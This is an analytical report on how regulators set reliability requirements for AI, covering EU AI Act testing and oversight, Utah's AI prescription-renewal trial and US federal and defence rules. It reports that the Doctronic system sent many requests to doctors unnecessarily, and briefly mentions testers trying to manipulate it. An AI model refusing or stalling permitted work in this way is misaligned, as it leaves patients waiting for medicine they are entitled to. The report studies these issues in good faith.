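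In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty would be difficult to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects how a system's design and setting cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

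Volunteers in the 2024 Nature study missed errors, which gives some support to the warning about automation bias. But being aware of the bias doesn't guarantee a better result, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Its only numerical rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

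Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, throughout the system's life. The deployer must also monitor the system and pass on relevant information. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

This could be the most useful of the duties because it produces evidence from real use. But estimating how many errors went unnoticed requires a random sample of ordinary cases, and the Act leaves the sampling method to the provider's plan.

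### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 allows providers to carry out the whole assessment themselves for seven of the eight areas on the list. For the eighth, biometrics, providers may need an outside assessor, but they can often avoid this by following harmonised standards. VDE, a German technical association, notes that the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, so a system that needs an outside assessor as a medical device will still need one.

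The maker of software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the remaining risk and declares that the product complies. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. In aviation, by contrast, an outside authority certifies the aircraft before it carries passengers.

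### The missing standards

Harmonised standards should turn words such as "appropriate" into procedures that engineers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the Commission's request. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that if a provider follows the standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. A regulator who disagrees would have to rebut that presumption.

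The standards are late, and the European Union gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the dates, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The duties for listed uses will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness are unfinished.

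A general standard covering exam marking, credit scoring and emergency calls can hardly set one error rate for all of them. It could still require providers to justify their thresholds, calculate the uncertainty in their results and report failures by severity. If it only required them to choose suitable metrics and document the choice, it would add little to Article 9. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect to standards.

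### An emergency-call triage tool

Suppose a small company builds a tool that transcribes emergency calls and suggests a priority for each one, leaving the decision to a dispatcher. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer, and a public ambulance service wants to start using it in 2028. The tool is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. The Act divides the obligations among the company, the model's developer and the ambulance service.

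| Organisation | Testing | Information it must give |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Evaluates the model in general, with no duty to test it on emergency calls | A description of the model to the triage company, and evaluation results to authorities on request |
| Triage company | Tests the tool against its own thresholds before sale, then monitors it | Accuracy figures and known limits to the ambulance service, and serious incidents to authorities |
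| Ambulance service | Monitors the tool in use, with no express duty to test it first | Risks and serious incidents to the triage company and authorities |

The triage company has to do most of the testing. Suppose it decides that the tool may rank no more than 1% of life-threatening calls too low. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the tool on 299 life-threatening calls and find none ranked too low. If 5% of all calls are life-threatening, a representative sample would need about 6,000 calls to include that many.

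Even this test could leave some callers poorly protected. If a tenth of the life-threatening calls go through an interpreter, the sample will include only about 30 of them. Even with no misses among those 30, the miss rate for that group could be as high as 9.5%. The company could collect more interpreted calls and report the result separately, but Article 13 requires this only "when appropriate".

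Article 53 sets out most of the model provider's duties. The provider has to document for the authorities how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. The triage company instead receives the information in Annex XII, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence; the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs; the technical means needed to integrate it; and the type and origin of its training and testing data.

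Annex XII does not mention error rates or test results, but Article 53 requires the documentation to give the customer a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A model provider that knew its model often misunderstood panicked speech would therefore find it hard to justify leaving this out, but providers have no duty to find out whether their models have this problem.

The triage company can ask for more in its contract. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers that specifies the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the text and made breaches punishable by fines. The triage company could use the agreement to demand information about known failure modes, a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. However, a small company has little bargaining power over a large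 AI developer. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may recommend contract terms but can't impose them.

The tool may also have more suppliers than the table shows, such as a separate company for speech recognition. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. The triage company would still need an agreement if it used an open model, because the exemption for open-source suppliers excludes general-purpose models. It would probably struggle to get one from a developer whose model it had just downloaded.

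The ambulance service must follow the instructions, assign competent and trained people to oversee the tool, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. As a public body, it must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties don't require it to test the tool on recordings of its own calls, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the triage company's figures apply locally.

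### When a deployer repurposes a general system

Now suppose the ambulance service sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank calls instead of buying the tool. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider because it has changed the purpose of a general system to a high-risk one. It must therefore do the risk management, testing, documentation and conformity assessment that the triage company would have done.

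The assistant's original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use could be enough. The exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its assistant to sort emergency calls, but the ambulance service would still have all of a provider's duties and would have to meet them without this help.

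The boundary is less clear when staff use a general assistant on their own initiative. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses one for all its employees. Its recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. A dispatcher who pastes call notes into an assistant for a summary would raise the same question. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. A high threshold also carries a risk, because a summary that leaves out chest pain can delay an ambulance just as a wrong priority can.

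Agents make it even harder to tell who chose the purpose. Schnurr notes that an agent with access to an organisation's systems might do high-risk work that nobody specifically assigned to it. Article 25, however, assumes that someone has deliberately changed the purpose.

### When the model changes

A year after the sale, the model provider releases a new version. The triage company needs a new conformity assessment if switching to it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose.

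Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which the vendor of a recruitment tool switches to a newer general-purpose model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the switch requires a new assessment depends largely on what the first one covered. Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes require a new one.

The triage company could state in its first assessment that it will adopt a new version only if that version passes the same test on fresh calls. This seems a sensible use of the rule because it makes the update depend on evidence, but it is uncertain whether regulators would accept a plan covering models that don't exist yet. Article 43's explicit exception for planned changes concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, not the replacement of a whole model.

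An update to one system can also make another perform worse, even if nobody has changed the second. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The provider of the scoring system recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores outside the range on which its provider tested it, so it may perform worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Software that assigns ambulances using the triage tool's priorities would have the same weakness.

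The transitional rule discourages updates to tools sold before December 2027. A triage tool already in use at a public ambulance service can stay outside the rules until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. If replacing the model counts as such a change, the company selling it can delay compliance by keeping the old model, even when a new one would miss fewer emergencies.

### Flexible or too vague

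Supporters of the Act's approach have a good argument for leaving error rates out of the law, which is that the acceptable rate depends on the use. A 1% error rate might be excellent for sorting job applications but unacceptable for ranking emergency calls. The right limit also depends on how well people do the work now and whether an error can be corrected before it does harm. Models also change faster than legislation, so a limit that was ambitious in 2024 could be far too lenient by the time the duties apply. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise examines how the strength of controls could vary with the risk.

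Flexible wording can still be enforceable, because a provider has to record its threshold before testing and an authority can compare that threshold with competitors' figures, human performance and incident reports. If the triage company accepted ranking 10% of life-threatening calls too low while its competitors accepted only 1%, it would need a convincing explanation.

The opposing argument is that this comparison happens late or not at all. When nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold, a lenient one may be discovered only after someone has died waiting for an ambulance. Even then, the authority would have to prove that the threshold was inappropriate, without a standard to measure it against. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define the three terms in its title. *Robustness and Cybersecurity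 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

Vague wording also hurts careful companies. A provider that spends months ruling out a 1% miss rate may lose a contract to one that tested 29 calls and declared a high accuracy figure. Buyers can't easily compare the two products if each provider has chosen its own metric.

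The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave the permitted error rate out of the Act, but not to leave out rules on the evidence providers must report. A common rule could require every provider to report its failure rate with an upper confidence limit, the number of test cases and the results for large groups of users, while leaving the permitted rate to each field. The standards could still supply such a rule. Until they do, the objection that the Act is too vague is stronger than the case for flexibility for uses in which providers assess themselves.

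### Cost and delay

Companies complain mainly about cost and uncertainty. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems would each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs. This is small for a large software company but could be a serious expense for a small one with several products.

A thorough test could use up the whole amount. If a specialist needed five minutes to grade each of the 6,000 calls in the triage example, one round of grading would take 500 hours and, at €60 an hour, cost €30,000. A new version of the model might require another round. Hospital records could reduce the cost by showing which calls were life-threatening, if the company could get permission to use them.

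The amendment gives smaller companies some relief, including simpler technical documentation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls this kind of change "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

There was a practical case for a delay. IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, denied that the EU was retreating from its rules. It also mentions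 media reports that large US and European technology companies had lobbied for weaker rules.

The delay gives companies 16 more months to sell software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls without meeting the Act's reliability duties. This leaves the people assessed with less protection, although other laws still apply. Many of the systems sold in that time will also qualify for the transitional rule. The extra time will be most useful if CEN and CENELEC finish the standards well before December 2027, because a provider that receives them only weeks before the deadline will have little time to design a test, collect representative cases and correct any problems it finds.

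## Medicine: Utah's prescription-renewal trial and US device rules

Utah has set a reliability requirement with specific numbers, which the EU's AI Act does not do. In October 2025 the state allowed Doctronic, a telehealth company, to have an AI system renew prescriptions, a task that US law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Doctors must review a set number of the system's decisions before it can act alone. The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to automate the process fully soon.

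### How the system renews a prescription

Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI products. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's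 Hospital Review).

The list of about 190 drugs includes statins, blood-pressure tablets, asthma inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It also includes blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. It leaves out controlled substances and injections.

The system must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, the case is too complex for the guidelines, or there are signs that the drug may be causing a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, but the system rejected the request and transferred it to a doctor on video.

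### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four cases (99.2%). Its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, but different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. With a sample of this size, the true rate of treatment mismatches could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence.

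That figure applies to urgent care, so the study was weak evidence about renewals, however good the match. An urgent-care patient usually arrives with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone may have taken for years is still safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a patient's past records matter most for long-term conditions.

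Besides the study, the state relied on several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists, who examined the proposed drug list, and it removed the drugs they considered too risky. But the five-member board that oversees the trial consists of AI specialists and includes no doctors, according to the Associated Press.

### What 250 reviews can show

The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

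The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the state must approve the move. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the state groups drugs by class, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

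The table applies the zero-failure bound to reviews that find no serious errors. It assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every such error.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest error rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 89% |

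If 250 reviews of a drug class find no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be 1.2%. If the system then renewed 100,000 of these prescriptions a year, 1,200 could contain a serious error. The reviews are good at finding common errors, but they have a 78% chance of missing an error that affects one renewal in 1,000, because it wouldn't occur in any of the 250 cases.

Individual drugs get much less testing than their class. The cardiovascular class contains more than 30 drugs, and one that accounts for 2% of the renewals would appear in about five of the 250 reviews. Five reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of 45% for that drug. This limitation is serious because many dangerous mistakes, such as missing an interaction with another medicine, are specific to a few drugs.

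The agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 cases in the second phase, which would provide stronger evidence than the first. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only a 10% sample. If those 100 reviews found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is worse than the bound from the first phase.

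Monthly sampling in the third phase is better at detecting a widespread problem than at protecting individual patients. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes three serious errors. A 10% sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Over a year at this rate, the samples would almost certainly include at least one error, but about nine in ten of the erroneous renewals would go unreviewed.

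### How much agreement is enough

The Doctronic agreement lists the measures that reviewers will track, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added pass marks in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

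The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system that barely passed could have a true disagreement rate of 3.6%, and one with a true rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing. The second threshold allows nine disagreements in 1,000, so a system that barely passed could have a true rate of about 1.6%.

In October 2026 Utah also let Nolla Health's system write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and must catch every "hard stop", a condition that rules the patient out, such as pregnancy. The hard-stop requirement separates dangerous errors from differences of opinion, which a single agreement rate would count the same way.

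But a test of hard stops shows little if few of the patients have one. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). If ten of those patients have a hard stop and the system catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of patients who have one.

Doctronic's results for its first five months, published in May, would not have met Legion's standard. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At these rates, the system would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would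 support about 22.

The comparison with Legion is rough because the sample was small and a disagreement did not necessarily mean the drug was wrong. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors who disagreed wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

However, the 97% makes the system look better than a full second review would. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so that review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had reviewed every recommendation and independently questioned 9%, at least one doctor would have objected to about 17% of them.

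In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials reported that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. Agreement at that rate is a reasonable standard for everyday judgements, on which doctors often differ, but it is much less reassuring about rare errors, because a few dangerous mistakes would hardly change the rate.

Severity grades are more informative here. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

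Doctronic employed the doctors who did the reviews, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The system also tends to be too cautious. Doctors considered 31% of its clinical handovers unnecessary, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests if every request it did not approve was a clinical handover. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

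That would help patients who are waiting unnecessarily for a doctor, but it would weaken the earlier evidence. The added approvals would be cases the old version refused, so the first 250 reviews in each group would contain no approvals like them. The state should require new reviews of such cases after any such change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns more generally that companies may change a system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

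### What the reviewing doctor cannot see

Doctors in the trial judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI system had collected. Their judgments were the standard for testing the system, but they depended partly on the system itself. If the system never asks about a recent hospital stay, a doctor may wrongly approve the renewal for the same reason the system did, and the review would record the shared error as agreement.

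In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients could stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the trial only after it began.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor still approved every prescription before it went out. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's concern about the later phases.

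The Office of AI Policy addressed the missing information in its May memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may also show declining kidney function, dangerously low blood pressure or a new diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder diagnosed after the patient started an antidepressant.

The office considered requiring patients to accept either access to these records or a free video appointment. It instead recommended encouraging patients to accept one of the two and recording their reasons if they declined. Its main concern was that a requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah. It also noted that other services already renew drugs without full records. For example, Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of a drug on file when the patient has no current authorisation from a doctor.

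The concern about access is reasonable, but two of the office's other arguments are weak. It noted that doctors review every renewal in the first phase, but that phase is meant to determine whether those reviews can stop. It also said the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which a kidney test is relevant, according to the same memorandum.

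The office did recognise the problem for some drugs. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed that the system ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. Patients would initially get 30 days' supply and have to see a doctor at about day 90. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before the prescription was released. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, the office proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

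These rules could prevent errors that are too rare to appear in 250 reviews, because an engineer can check directly that the software blocks every renewal without a recent blood test. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide for irregular heartbeats and butalbital for headaches.

### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

Patients can sue over a harmful renewal, just as they could before the trial. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and companies must either buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

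Utah's licensing division, however, agreed not to take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI system, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, since a standard has less force if the regulator has promised not to enforce it.

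Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and removing the cap for renewals in the trial. It now prohibits companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Liability for errors gives a company more reason to prevent them. With a $200 cap and a $4 fee, Doctronic could have paid the maximum on 2% of its renewals before the payments exceeded its income from all renewals. Without the cap, a single serious injury could cost more than the fees from many thousands of renewals.

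### Where federal device rules apply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under federal law, intended use largely determines whether software is a device. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model to diagnose or treat disease may be making a device, and if so, it needs evidence for that medical use. The model itself does not become a device just because people can ask it about their symptoms.

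The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from medical device rules. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A tool that shows a doctor the reasons for and against a renewal might qualify. A system that questions the patient and sends the prescription itself would have much more difficulty qualifying, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect.

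Doctronic's executives argue that their system practises medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts believe the system falls under the FDA's authority. The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

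Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require authorisation. If it does require authorisation, Utah's agreement would not protect Doctronic, because the agreement suspends only state enforcement.

Federal review could help with updates. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, and the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for changes within that plan. For a renewal system, the plan could require a new round of doctors' reviews for each model version. This would address Mello's concern more directly than Utah's original agreement, which doesn't specify what testing a new version needs.

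Utah is also considering licensing AI systems in a similar way to doctors. One idea in its presentation to the medical board combines training that the FDA evaluates with a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports a licensing framework with common standards.

Supervised practice seems a better basis for licensing than an examination, because a language model can pass a difficult examination and still fail at simple tasks. For the same reason, a licence would have to be limited to a narrow set of tasks. It would also have to name a particular version of the model, since a company can replace the model overnight.

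### Whether a doctor's review is enough, and what it costs

The American College of Physicians opposes letting the system act alone until independent evidence shows that this is safe and effective. Doctronic's founders reply that patients are already dying because they can't get their medicines. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they attribute 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking medication as prescribed and call the status quo "the biggest risk".

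The founders are right that refusing a renewal can do harm. Someone who runs out of apixaban has a higher risk of stroke, and a safety test that counts only wrong approvals would not measure that harm. But the figure of 125,000 greatly overstates what automatic renewals could achieve.

Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be roughly 1,250 deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. That would be about 375 deaths, only some of them due to expired prescriptions. The original estimate is of deaths associated with missed medication, so some of those patients might have died anyway.

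Patients can already use the system at any hour while a doctor reviews its decisions, so many of the benefits of easier access do not depend on autonomy. Even those deaths are therefore not an argument for removing the doctor. The case for removing the doctor depends on how many more people would get their medicine in time if nobody reviewed the decision first. In its status report, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

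The value of the doctor's review is also uncertain. Volunteers in the 2024 *Nature* study often accepted wrong answers, though they were not experts. The Office of AI Policy notes that ordinary renewals often go through a queue in which a covering doctor gives each request little attention. A doctor who agrees with the system nine times out of ten may start approving its recommendations almost automatically. The published results support neither Oskowitz's claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" nor the assumption that a doctor will catch its mistakes.

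Utah could measure this during the first phase by adding invented requests that contain planted errors to the doctors' queue and making sure none reached a pharmacy. If the doctors caught all of 50 planted errors, their miss rate on errors of that kind would be below about 6% at 95% confidence. If they caught only 40 of the 50, the bound from 250 clean reviews would rise from just 1.2% to about 1.5%, but the doctors would be missing a fifth of the system's serious errors.

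The state could then randomly assign requests for low-risk drugs to a doctor's review or automatic renewal. Comparing how many days patients in each group went without medicine, and how many had side effects, would show whether the review prevents more harm than its delay causes, which agreement rates can't show.

In the meantime, the system could immediately issue a short supply instead of an unreviewed 90-day renewal, and a doctor could review the case before the patient needs more. Utah already accepts this compromise in its emergency refill rules, which let a pharmacist supply up to 30 days of medicine or the quantity last dispensed. A short supply would not suit drugs that can do serious harm within days, but for many common medicines it would prevent a gap in treatment and limit how long a mistake could last.

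## US government rules for high-impact AI and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Utah set its terms for Doctronic as a regulator, but a government can also set reliability requirements as a buyer, by refusing to pay for or use a system until it passes a test. The US federal government does this for its agencies through a budget-office memo, and for weapons through a Defense Department directive. In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to let the department use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered the models too unreliable.

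### What agencies must do before using high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as safety, civil rights or access to public services. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, judging benefit claims and forecasting crime.

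A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But a benefits office could argue, as under the EU's exemption for preparatory work, that an AI-written summary of a claim is not a principal basis for its decision on the claim. That argument is weak if staff rarely open the full file. An official in the same agency decides whether to accept the argument, although the agency must publish a summary of that official's decision.

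Before deploying a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency has no access to the model's code or data, it can query the service and observe the answers, or send test cases to the vendor and get the results. Querying the service is safer, because a vendor that has seen the cases could train the next version on them.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process and covers data quality and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, when appropriate, let people appeal to a human. The system needs a fail-safe only "when practicable".

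### A duty to stop, but no error rate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. They also need a plan to suspend a system that is not performing at "an appropriate level". But the memo sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test cases. An agency could find that its system wrongly rejects 5% of eligible claims, record the figure, and keep using the system once an official has accepted the risk. The comparison with the existing process could provide a limit if the agency measured its staff's error rate and refused to use any system with a higher one.

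Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must review each waiver every year and publish a summary. The officer is an awkward choice to grant exceptions because the job also includes promoting AI adoption.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told IAPP that the memo refined existing rules, so agencies should not have to start again. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies met the deadline. Agencies must publish compliance plans, waiver summaries and, in most cases, a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the memo does not require them to publish test results or error rates.

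### Putting a requirement in a contract

M-25-21 advises agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring and improving performance. A contract can be much more specific than a government-wide memo because it concerns one system and one job. For the benefits system, the contract could require that a test of 473 eligible claims produce no more than one wrongful rejection, which would show with 95% confidence that the wrongful rejection rate is below 1%. It could also require the vendor to announce model changes, pay for retesting and refund fees if later audits find too many errors.

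Suppliers can also set limits by contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy excludes some applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Such a clause gives buyers a legally binding warning about reliability.

### What the Defense Department requires of autonomous weapons

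M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The main policy for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the earlier policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version still requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

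Developers must verify that a weapon meets its specification, validate that it suits its purpose, and test it under realistic conditions. The weapon must work against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check after every change that critical safety features still work.

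Testing a weapon against an adaptive opponent is much harder than running the acceptance tests described earlier, because an enemy will look for cases the tests left out. Even if a weapon correctly ignored 299 decoys, that would be little evidence that it would ignore decoys the enemy builds after seeing it in action.

The directive sets no failure rate either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. The new wording also better reflects what tests can show.

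Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval.

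Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

A large language model would have particular trouble with the requirement that tests show, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The court's order notes that nobody can update Claude like conventional software, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Engineers could change the software around the model more quickly, but a replacement model would need new tests and perhaps new approval.

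### How the dispute began

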